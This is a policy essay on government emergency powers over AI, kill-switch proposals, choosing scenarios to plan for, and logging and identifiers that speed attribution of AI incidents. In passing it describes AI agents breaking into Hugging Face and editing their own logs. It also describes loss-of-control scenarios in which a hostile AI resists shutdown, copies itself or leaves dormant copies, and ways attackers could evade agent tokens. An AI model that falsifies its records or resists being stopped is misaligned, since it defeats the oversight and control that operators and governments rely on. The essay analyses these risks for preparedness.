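The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions involving foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. It could support sanctions on a foreign hacking group, but would be poorly suited to an American company whose AI agent had attacked other American companies. Even a foreign AI model might be difficult to restrict. In 2020 federal judges blocked an attempt to use IEEPA against the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because the Act exempts informational materials. A developer might argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers or its published parameters.

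Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in 2018, uses IEEPA against election interference. It covers only deceptive or unlawful acts by a foreign government, or someone acting for it, that have the purpose or effect of influencing an election. Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls would therefore fall outside it. The order gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, and the attorney general and homeland security secretary another 45 to report on its effects on election infrastructure and campaigns. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the first period ends on 18 December, which is reasonable for sanctions but too late to protect the vote.

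The Stafford Act works much faster. President Clinton declared an emergency under it on 19 April 1995, the day a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, before investigators had publicly identified the bomber. Under the Act, an emergency is a situation in which federal help is needed to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe, so a president could declare one over an unexplained water outage.

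The Act's larger category, "major disaster", depends partly on cause. It covers natural catastrophes and, regardless of cause, fires, floods and explosions. A long power cut caused by an AI agent wouldn't clearly qualify unless it involved a fire, flood or explosion. In any case, the Act mainly provides money, supplies and staff. It lets the government send generators to a hospital, but not order an AI company to stop its model.

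Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closer to a power to shut down communications, but it dates from 1934 and treats radio and wire differently. The president may close radio stations in a state of public peril, disaster or other national emergency, but must proclaim a war or a threat of war to close wire facilities, which carry most internet traffic. Officials who didn't know whether China or a runaway AI agent had caused an outage would therefore have to imply that they suspected a foreign enemy before they could close wire facilities.

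In electricity law, too, only some powers depend on the cause. The energy secretary can issue emergency orders to protect the grid from a "malicious act using electronic communication". If an AI agent disrupted the grid while trying to fix a fault, a company could reasonably argue that nobody had acted maliciously. A separate power covers electricity shortages from several listed causes "or other causes", so the secretary could use it without determining the agent's intent. But that power is about generating, delivering and transmitting electricity, and wouldn't obviously extend to an AI provider.

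No American power in the table clearly allows the government to order a domestic company to suspend a model because the model might be causing harm.

### The United Kingdom

Part 2 (*Emergency powers*) of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest domestic power in the table. Under the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to welfare includes death, injury, and disruption to water or energy supplies, communications, transport or health services. The event can happen abroad.

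Ministers can make emergency regulations only if they are satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and that the regulations are necessary, urgent and proportionate. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity, confiscating property and giving people orders. If the water utility's outage threatened serious damage, ministers could order the utility and its vendor to disconnect the AI agent on the first morning, without having to decide whether the agent had malfunctioned or a criminal was using its account.

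The Act also lets ministers treat a new regulation as necessary if they can't find out whether an existing power applies without risking serious delay. But the kinds of damage it lists don't include harm to elections, so a fake recording that misled voters wouldn't by itself threaten any of them, however serious its effect on the result.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published a report on AI emergencies that appears to contradict all this. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its claim that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". CLTR wanted ministers to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to models.

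The claim is too strong if taken literally, because emergency regulations could probably do each of those things within the UK. It is more persuasive as a claim about what would work. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the report's author, told TIME that officials might pull levers and find that "they're not really attached to anything". A company with its staff and servers in California might ignore a British order, and the regulations can't impose a prison sentence of more than three months. The Act is also little use until an emergency is at least imminent. If officials suspected that a model was dangerous but needed the company's records to be sure, they couldn't use emergency regulations to get them.

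Governments have also never used the Act's Part 2 powers, preferring laws written for particular sectors such as energy and water, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views. The document tells planners not to assume that the powers will be available. AI has no comparable emergency law, so ministers would be using untested powers on an unfamiliar industry.

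The call for views ran from 14 July to 4 October 2026, ahead of a review due in 2027. It followed a recommendation from the Covid-19 inquiry to consider using Part 2 as a temporary framework until Parliament can pass a more specific law. Such a framework could suit an AI emergency, but none of the questions about emergency powers mentions AI. The government aims to respond by 27 December.

A more specific law may pass first. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government issue directions to organisations it regulates. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes wording from Baroness Lloyd of Effra that ties these directions to "a risk to national security interests", a test that doesn't require officials to know who created the risk. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the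 government proposed a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would address CLTR's complaint about information, at least in theory, but it wouldn't by itself let ministers switch a model off.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, under Article 93, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

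The Commission doesn't have to show who misused a model, or that the model caused a particular incident. To request safety measures because of systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk across the EU. Article 93 requires only that a request to restrict or withdraw a model be necessary and appropriate. This gives the Commission considerable discretion, but officials need to know which model to act against, and evaluating one may take longer than an attack.

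The power also applies to models on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, so there would have been nothing to withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own copy, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The British government also recognises the danger, but *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) discusses AI mainly as a longer-term challenge to the economy, jobs and social trust.

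China's Emergency Response Law covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery without requiring officials to identify a culprit. But it sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents, which include attacks and unrest. An unexplained AI-related blackout could be an accident or a social security incident, and the classification might affect which agencies take charge.

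Guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, add ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, but they are guidance for providers and don't create a new power to shut down a model. Zhang and colleagues observe that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. The risk's inclusion in the national plan shows that Beijing takes it seriously, but local officials may still not know how to respond to an AI agent.

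### Should governments be able to restrict a model before they know the cause?

Several British parliamentarians want new emergency powers over AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the cyber bill would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Sobel, a Labour MP, drew it up with the campaign group ControlAI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the amendment as a response to catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. American lawmakers have put forward an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

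Supporters argue that proof will come too late. Shaffer Shane thinks the government might need to act within hours, and in the Hugging Face case identifying the source took nine days. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) would have a government agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate and investigate the cause in a later phase.

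That is the right order for disconnecting an infected machine, but it is harder to follow with a model. For nine days, nobody could have told a minister which model to restrict. The minister could have done nothing, guessed, or shut down many models at once. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion itself. Lack of proof is therefore a reason to want a power that doesn't depend on proof, but it also makes it hard to decide which model to use that power on.

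Sobel's wording has a related problem. His power applies only in an *AI* emergency, so officials would have to decide that AI was involved before using it, and often they won't know. On the evening of the US ground stop, they might have switched off the FAA's new AI tool and left the faulty router connection running. A power to disconnect any system that seems to be spreading harm would avoid this mistake, but it would be much broader and so easier to abuse.

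The British government rejected a kill switch on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a kill switch, but a weaker argument against having one, because a shutdown could still stop an agent running in a British data centre, or cut it off from British hospitals.

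A different proposal would avoid the need for attribution by restricting AI systems before any incident. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill, also from Sobel and ControlAI, that would ban AI systems capable of rendering human authorities ineffective. Officials wouldn't have to prove what caused an outage, but they would have to predict what a system could do, and companies would dispute those predictions too.

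#### Pretexts, mistakes and dependent services

Critics fear that governments would use the power for other purposes, and the record of internet shutdowns gives them some reason to. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and governments often justify them as necessary for security or public order. A minister who disliked a chatbot's answers to voters could call them a threat to an election. Uncertainty about the cause would make that claim harder to disprove, as it did in Romania, where the highest court annulled a vote over a campaign whose backers are still in dispute.

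Honest officials could make mistakes as well. In the attacks on online shops in autumn 2026, an official who noticed Claude Code might have ordered Anthropic to act, although a DeepSeek model was probably doing the work. An attacker could also exploit the power by planting evidence that leads a government to shut down a model its own hospitals or cyber defenders rely on.

Many services might depend on the same model. Losing it during a cyberattack could slow the response, since investigators now use AI to read logs. In a survey by the software company Proton, cited by ITPro, 74 per cent of respondents feared losing access to services through a US government "kill switch" for cloud computing. Proton benefits from that fear because it sells alternatives to American services, but the dependence is real, and it means that a British order might harm British users more than the foreign company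 it was aimed at.

#### Would safeguards be enough?

A time limit forces ministers to justify continuing a measure. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after they are made. Investigators may need longer. The detailed official accounts of the US ground stop, the French freezer attack and the Iberian blackout all took more than seven days, and the Iberian account took more than 30.

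Legislators can judge whether a measure is still needed without knowing what caused the incident, so uncertainty about the cause isn't a reason to drop the time limits. But the Act lets ministers make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so the limits work only if Parliament is willing to reject the new ones. Even a week could be too long for a small company whose product depends on the restricted model.

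Graded steps address more of the objections. A law could require officials to start with the narrowest measure likely to work and to give stronger justification for broader ones. The scheme below is a hypothetical example.

| Step | What officials would have to show | Who a mistake would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Order a provider to preserve its records | Reason to suspect that its model was involved | Almost nobody |
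| Suspend one account or running agent | Evidence linking it to the harm | One customer |
| Switch off one function, such as running commands on other computers | Evidence of harm through several accounts | Customers who need that function |
| Suspend the model for everyone | Grave harm under way, and a reason why narrower steps won't work | Every user, including hospitals and investigators |

The first step would preserve the evidence needed for the second. If OpenAI's agents had been running in a customer's account, suspending that account might have stopped them without interrupting anyone else's service. The scheme would work badly against an agent that copied itself faster than officials could move up the table, so the law would have to let them skip steps and explain why. It would also do little about open-weight models on private machines, which officials would have to find and disconnect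 themselves.

Judicial review comes after the harm, so it can't restore a day of lost hospital service or the last weekend of an election campaign. Judges may also defer to ministers on national security, particularly if the evidence is secret. Judicial review can still discourage ministers from acting on a pretext, because a minister who expects to explain a decision in court has a reason to record the evidence for it at the time. The Civil Contingencies Act treats emergency regulations as secondary legislation for human rights purposes, which allows a court to strike them down. The Act permits compensation when the government takes or destroys property, but doesn't require it. A new law could require a hearing within a day or two and compensation for businesses harmed by a mistaken order.

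With those safeguards, there is a good case for giving governments power over the first two steps, where mistakes do little harm and delay can destroy evidence. The case for suspending a whole model is much weaker while officials can't tell which model is responsible. It becomes stronger if they can identify the model but not who was behind it, since the harm might continue whether a criminal, a foreign agent or no one was directing it.

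## Which scenarios most need an emergency plan?

A legal power to disconnect an AI system is of little use if nobody has decided who will give the order, which systems to disconnect first and whom to warn. An emergency plan settles these questions beforehand. But plans take time to write and more time to practise, and no government can have a detailed one for every disaster in which AI might play a part. Governments have to pick a few scenarios and leave the others to their general arrangements for power cuts, epidemics and cyberattacks.

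### Five criteria

The most obvious criterion is severity, meaning the harm a scenario could do at its plausible worst. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that existing thresholds vary widely. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, sets one at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can make an incident "serious". These thresholds help determine which risks companies must assess and which incidents they must report. A planner can set the threshold for an emergency plan nearer to California's, since ordinary emergency services already cope with accidents that kill one or two people.

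An emergency plan matters more when an incident moves fast, because officials have less time to decide what to do once it starts. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market within fifteen minutes, too quickly for officials to meet and agree on a response. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too far. The halt works even when nobody knows the cause, which is useful because experts still disagree about what caused the 2010 crash.

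The third criterion is whether an incident spreads across sectors or borders. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, so organisations that had never worked together needed help from the same engineers. Organisations in that position can't easily agree on who should get help first while their own systems are down.

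Reversibility comes fourth. Gomez and colleagues break it into four questions, each of which matters only if the answer to the one before is yes:

1. Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm?
2. Can the operator regain control of the system?
3. Can engineers restore what it damaged, such as a corrupted model?
4. Can society recover what it lost, such as trust in its institutions?

For each question, officials would estimate *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If engineers have contained an agent but can never direct it again, it scores about 0 on the first question and 1 on the second, and the scheme then sets the third and fourth scores to 1 as well. On the first day, officials would use the highest *D* that fits the evidence.

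This worst-case rule comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher showed that when an action might do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping other options open has a value of its own. The argument also applies to the response to an incident. Cutting off a hospital's computers can do permanent harm, so officials who assume the worst about an incident should do the same when judging their response.

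The last criterion is how much the right response depends on the cause. Attribution can wait until the emergency is over if every plausible cause requires the same action, but if two causes require opposite actions, officials need either to identify the cause quickly or to have a plan for acting without knowing it.

### What is it worth to know the cause?

An example with invented numbers can put a value on knowing the cause. Suppose an outage has two equally likely causes, an AI agent spreading between machines and a faulty software update, and officials can either disconnect the machines or leave them running. If an agent is responsible, disconnecting the machines would prevent a net 80 units of harm. If the update is responsible, disconnecting them would only cut off a hospital that depends on them, causing 60 units of harm.

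If officials disconnect without knowing the cause, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60, or 10. If they could learn the cause first, they would disconnect only when there was an agent, for an expected benefit of 0.5 × 80, or 40. Knowing the cause is therefore worth 30, so they should accept at most 30 in harm while waiting to find out.

Gomez and colleagues reject a similar criterion. They considered 27 possible features of an incident and left out intent, because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours and don't need it to decide whether to call in other countries. International health rules similarly require a country to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

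A government should raise the alarm before it knows an attacker's motive, because if it waits to find out, it will usually ask for help too late. Planners, however, choose which scenarios to prepare for months earlier. If the cause of an incident will matter and nobody will know it on the day, that is a reason to decide in advance what to do until it is known.

The five criteria don't include likelihood because nobody has good figures for it in most of these scenarios. Likelihood still affects how much money a plan should get, and much of the disagreement about priorities is about how likely each scenario is.

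### What published schemes select

Much of the published work concentrates on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND Europe (2025), examines cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. The researchers found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs to watch for. They recommend that AI developers define and rehearse escalation procedures. The report's scope excludes deliberate misuse and failures of narrower systems, such as a program that only balances a power grid.

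Zhang and colleagues select two scenarios for China: an AI system that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, and one that escapes its creators' control and gathers resources to copy itself. They set a high threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They put prevention ahead of emergency response, so most of their proposals concern testing models before an incident. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives little guidance to an official already facing an outage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American scheme, also covered the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor and called for pre-set triggers and regular drills.

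The fullest use of cause as a criterion is in Gruetzemacher (2026), *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He considers only catastrophic cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, no response can help, so he would spend money on preventing such cases from arising. He divides the remainder into accidental and adversarial loss of control:

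| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | Systems interact too fast, or people have come to depend on them too heavily, for anyone to step in | A system deliberately resists attempts to stop it |
| Response | Automatic circuit breakers that engineers can reset quickly | Measures that people authorise step by step |
| When to lift the measures | Once the interaction has stopped and basic checks are complete | Once experts have verified that the system can't return |

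(His accidental category is wider than loss of control as defined earlier, since it includes a society's slow slide into dependence on AI.)

The bottom row shows why the cause can matter even when the first step is the same. Officials might begin by disconnecting a data centre whether they face an accident or a hostile AI system. They can reconnect it fairly soon after an accident, but if a hostile system has left dormant copies of itself elsewhere, reconnecting gives it another chance to do harm. Officials who mistake a hostile system for an accident will therefore reconnect too early, and those who make the opposite mistake may needlessly keep hospitals offline for weeks.

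Yet Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his scheme, and he writes that the response should work even if both work poorly. That seems doubtful, because the main choice depends on knowing whether there is an adversary. This may be hard to tell, since one of his accidental categories consists of AI systems whose combined behaviour resembles a deliberate attack. He suggests that catastrophes may often be easier to detect than smaller incidents, which is probably true of noticing that something is badly wrong but much less true of finding the cause.

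Gruetzemacher also sorts responses by how much they would disrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, and Class 1 could shut down networks or whole groups of data centres. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. He wants extremely confident verification first, but concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly.

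Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider a wider range of scenarios in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, from the London policy institute Chatham House. They cover malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. Their examples include a coup that combines cyberattacks with deepfakes of national leaders, autonomous weapons that start a war by misidentifying a target, and a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers that halts banking, healthcare and food distribution. They expect one failure to set off others, want governments to define trigger conditions in advance, and warn against misattribution.

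This is the broadest of the lists, but the scenarios are not ranked or given probabilities, even though they appear under the question of which AI crises are most likely. The paper is also about how a crisis might push governments to cooperate, which favours dramatic events over quiet ones. The list would be unlikely to include a utility that loses an hour of service every week because of bad AI advice.

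### When to call in other countries

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed thresholds. Officials would work through these questions in order:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was AI a causal factor? | If no, drop the incident. If unclear, keep it and investigate further |
| Do the rules exclude this use of AI, for example by the military? | If yes, drop it, though the paper itself proposes no exclusions |
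| Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's parameters? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop its system? | If yes to any, escalate at once |
| Does the incident share a root cause with others in the past 30 to 90 days? | If yes, assess them together |
| Is the harm in the top two of five levels of severity? | If yes, escalate |
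| Has it harmed two or more countries, or will containing it require action abroad? | If yes, escalate |
| Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If yes, escalate |
| Did a near miss expose a serious weakness that other systems may share? | If yes, send an alert |

The researchers tried the scheme on ten real incidents. Five, including the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The question about shared causes proved useful in the case of Grok, an AI model that users of the social network X prompted to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. No single image met the threshold, but at the peak Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour. The results aren't fully consistent with the rules, because the researchers dropped a case of military targeting as out of scope, although they say elsewhere that no domain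 should be out of scope.

Officials may not know on the morning of an outage whether AI was involved, so the first question is a poor place to start. Keeping unclear cases open helps only if someone considers AI as a possible cause. The test of whether the developer can stop its system has a similar problem. Until 20 July 2026, nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, so no developer could have confirmed that it was able to stop them. If the test treats an unknown developer as one that hasn't confirmed this, every unidentified agent would set off an international alarm, including one that robs online shops. Otherwise, the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone more than a week without meeting the test.

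An incident can also be a planning priority even if it falls below the threshold for escalation. False evacuation messages in one city might never justify calling another government, but the city still needs a plan for contradicting them.

### Six scenarios compared

The ratings below are the author's judgement of the worst plausible version of each scenario. In the second-to-last column, "high" means that the harm is hard to undo, and in the last column it means that different causes call for very different responses.

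| Scenario | Severity | Speed | Spread | Hard to reverse | Response depends on cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclaimed attack on several utilities | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| AI agent spreading across cloud services | High | High | High | High | High |
| Failure of a widely used AI provider | Medium | High | High | Low | High |
| Grid failure with AI in the control room | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
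| Fabricated emergency messages during a real outage | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Synthetic media and a registration-system failure in election week | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A scenario should have its own emergency plan if it is severe, unfolds quickly and calls for a different response depending on the cause. If it is severe and fast but the response would be much the same whatever the cause, a well-rehearsed general plan should be enough. How widely the harm could spread and how easily it could be reversed then help to decide which plan to write first.

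By that rule, the spreading agent comes first. If a criminal is directing it, suspending an account and making an arrest may end the attack. If nobody is directing it, the developer is probably the best source of help, and may be abroad. Disconnecting the wrong data centre could cut off unrelated services. A plan would therefore need a contact at each large cloud company, a list of the essential services each one supports, and conditions for reconnecting them. Its severity rating is the most doubtful in the table, since no publicly known agent has done damage on this scale. Someone who thinks today's agents couldn't survive for long against determined engineers might rate it medium.

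In the attack on utilities, the first hours of the response are much the same whoever is responsible. Engineers isolate the affected controls, run what they can by hand and protect hospitals. Attribution matters more for foreign policy. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to prepare for conflict if China was responsible and to seek China's help if an AI agent was. A plan should separate the emergency response from foreign policy decisions, so that restoring water doesn't wait until officials agree on who was responsible.

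The failure of an AI provider is less deadly, assuming that hospitals and emergency services can still work without it. Governments will want the model back quickly if the provider has had a technical fault, but they should want it to stay off if the provider shut it down because it was doing something dangerous. The provider can usually tell them which has happened, so the plan may need little more than a tested phone line and instructions for working without the model.

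Grid operators already have procedures for restarting a network after a collapse, and most of the steps are the same whatever the cause. They could add an instruction to stop using the AI system until someone has checked it. This would cause little disruption if staff still know how to work without the system. The rating is medium because the cause can affect the restart. If somebody has tampered with the information the system bases its advice on, other tools that use the same information may also be unsafe.

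Fabricated messages can do harm within minutes, for instance by telling people that contaminated water is safe. But officials can contradict them without knowing who wrote them, as the White House did with the New Hampshire calls. To do this, officials need a channel that people already trust and that works without mains power, such as battery-powered radio or loudspeaker vans. That channel would also be useful in a flood, so it belongs in the general plan.

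In election week, the false media and the failed registration system may be unrelated, and officials shouldn't imply otherwise. Printed copies of the electoral roll would let people vote after either a crash or an attack, but the cause affects which copy to use. After a crash, the most recent copy is best. If an intruder has been altering the roll for a month, the most recent copy may be wrong and an older one safer. A failure that would be a nuisance months before an election can keep people from voting if it lasts through polling day.

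### Rare catastrophes or common failures?

Some researchers would put rare loss of control first because it could do far more damage than the other scenarios. Governments also have no experience of it, and a response that crosses borders and shuts down networks would be very hard to improvise.

A calculation with invented numbers shows this argument's strength and weakness. Suppose an uncontrolled AI agent would kill 100,000 people, while common misuse and malfunction kill 100 people a year. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in 100 each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and planning for it should come first. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is ten. The two priorities are equal at one in 1,000, and nobody has the evidence to say whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

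One reason to start with misuse and failure is that they are already happening. In most of the AI hacking incidents in the public dataset described earlier, the AI only assisted a person. Officials can also learn from common incidents whether a plan works, while a plan for an unprecedented catastrophe may contain a serious mistake that nobody discovers until it is too late. But staff who practise only on common cases, and get used to reconnecting systems quickly after ordinary faults, may do the same when a hostile agent is still present.

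Forecasts might help to settle how likely some of these events are. One attempt is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question about critical infrastructure in the 19 countries that belong to the G20. For the answer to be yes, three things had to happen before 1 July 2026:

- Attackers used AI in a substantial way.
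- A government, major security company or similar body attributed the attack to a state or a state-linked group.
- The attack measurably disrupted infrastructure, for example through an outage of at least two hours.

Between 19 December 2025 and the deadline, 67 people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final forecast was a 4 per cent chance of yes, and the question resolved as no.

That result offers limited reassurance. Someone who forecast 30 per cent would also have expected a no, so a single outcome does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The 4 per cent was the last figure before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack, so it doesn't measure the risk over a whole year.

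The conditions also exclude most of the scenarios in the table. An unclaimed attack on several utilities would have counted as a no, however many people it killed, unless someone attributed it to a state in time. Malfunctions, unauthorised agent actions and attacks by criminals didn't count. France took 28 days to blame Iran for the freezer attack of October 2026, and a similar delay would have disqualified any attack in the question's last four weeks. The freezer attack came three months too late to count. It would probably have met the conditions on attribution and disruption, but the published French evidence didn't mention AI.

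A third approach avoids much of this uncertainty by planning for effects. A hospital with generator fuel and paper records is better off whether a hostile state, a failed update or an AI agent has cut its power. Gruetzemacher supports such preparation, including secure supplies of food and medicine, although his argument starts from rare catastrophes. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it.

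Planning for effects is the best place to start, because it is useful under every estimate of the probabilities. Officials also need short, separate instructions for the spreading agent and the attack on utilities, because planning for effects doesn't cover when to reconnect a data centre or whether to ask a rival government for help. These instructions would mainly contain contacts, lists of dependent services and rules for ending emergency measures, and would cost far less than generators. Preparing to switch off a country's electricity to stop an AI system is much harder to justify while nobody can reliably tell a hostile agent from an accident.

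## What would make attribution faster and more reliable?

In most of the slow cases, someone already had useful evidence, but the people who needed it didn't know it existed or couldn't get it. Better records would preserve that evidence, and reporting duties would bring it to an agency that could compare it with other reports. An investigator with legal powers could get it from a company that preferred not to share it, and governments could share it with each other through a communication line set up between them. These remedies help with different parts of the original five questions: whether an AI system was involved, which model and running copy it was, who deployed it, whether anyone told it to cause the harm, and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

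### Logs and identifiers

A useful agent log contains the records that outage investigators need, including instructions, approvals, the permissions the agent relied on, and the time of each step. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues consider such logs alongside real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. At the water utility, a complete log would show whether the agent sent the commands, which copy did so, and whether anyone had told it to.

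An agent that can edit its own log can falsify it, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face case did. A separate program should therefore record the commands the computer actually runs and store them where the agent can't write. Engineers can also chain the entries by adding to each one a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recalculate all the later ones, and an outside party that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. Chaining can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

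The log also has to last until investigators ask for it. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, such as those that help run water and electricity networks. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) reports that organisations take an average of eight months to identify and contain a data breach. That includes containment, so a six-month log would often still exist when the victim noticed the breach, but investigators would have little time to request it. A provider that deleted its records after 30 days would usually have none left by then.

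Even when the victim and the provider both have good logs, they need a way to match them. An identifier could supply the link that Chocron and colleagues found missing:

1. The provider checks who its customer is and gives the customer's agent a signed token, a piece of data that nobody can forge without the provider's secret key.
2. The agent presents the token whenever it connects to another organisation's system.
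3. That system checks the signature and stores the token in its log.
4. After an incident, the victim sends the token to the provider, which looks up the session and the customer.

A token would identify the running copy of the AI system and the account behind it, within minutes if the provider cooperates. The victim needn't learn the customer's name, because the token can be a random number that only the provider can link to the customer. The International Telecommunication Union has an initiative on identity for people and AI agents (Global Times, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026), which may lead to common standards.

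American phone companies already sign calls to vouch for the caller's number, but a signature is reliable only if the company properly checks the number first. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire the highest level of assurance, although the number displayed belonged to somebody else. The company later paid $1 million to settle with the regulator.

Attackers can avoid this system fairly easily. They can leave off the token and make the agent look like a person using a browser. If they use a company's stolen credentials, the token will be genuine but identify the wrong deployer, though it will still lead investigators to the session. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines decide whether to keep a log or use a token. Egan and Nie point out that Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 campaign only because the attackers were using its platform, and they expect most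 AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. Even a well-meaning developer's agent might stop presenting its token once it left its test environment.

Identifiers would be most useful for ruling out legitimate agents. If most of these agents carried tokens, an investigator could quickly exclude them or find one that had malfunctioned. This would save much more time in cases of malfunction than in cases of misuse.

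The main objection to logging what agents do is privacy. An agent that reads someone's email, books their medical appointments and drafts letters to their lawyer produces a log almost as private as a diary. Thieves, the police and the other side in a divorce would all want it. A company may also be unable to keep its promises about how it will handle such records. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence.

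The text in an AI system's records includes its instructions, so it is the best evidence of whether anyone ordered the harm. Deleting the text after a few weeks and keeping only the list of actions for longer would lose that evidence. It may be better to keep the text encrypted, with an independent body holding part of the key, and to require providers to freeze the relevant records as soon as an investigator asks.

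The privacy objection to keeping logs is much weaker for agents that developers run in their own tests, because those logs contain no customers' private information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this kind. A law could require developers to keep full, long-term logs of internal tests of powerful models, and leave the harder question of customers' records for later.

### How sure must a company be before it reports?

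Victims of cyberattacks already have to report quickly in many places. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, EU and UK data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services among others, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, even if the investigation has barely begun, and are the same whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

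These duties give officials early reports, but little information about AI. A NIS2 early warning should indicate whether the victim suspects a malicious act, but it has no equivalent question about whether an AI system was involved. Adding one would take almost no effort, though victims would often have to answer "unknown".

Incident-reporting laws for AI companies differ in their deadlines and in how sure a company must be that an incident has happened and that its system caused it.

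| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Certainty required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; for a death, suspicion of a link | Little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
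| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for such disruption; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The company establishes that its model caused the harm, or suspects it with reasonable likelihood | In use by companies that signed it |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer has discovered a "critical safety incident"; no stated level of causal certainty | In force since 1 January 2026 |
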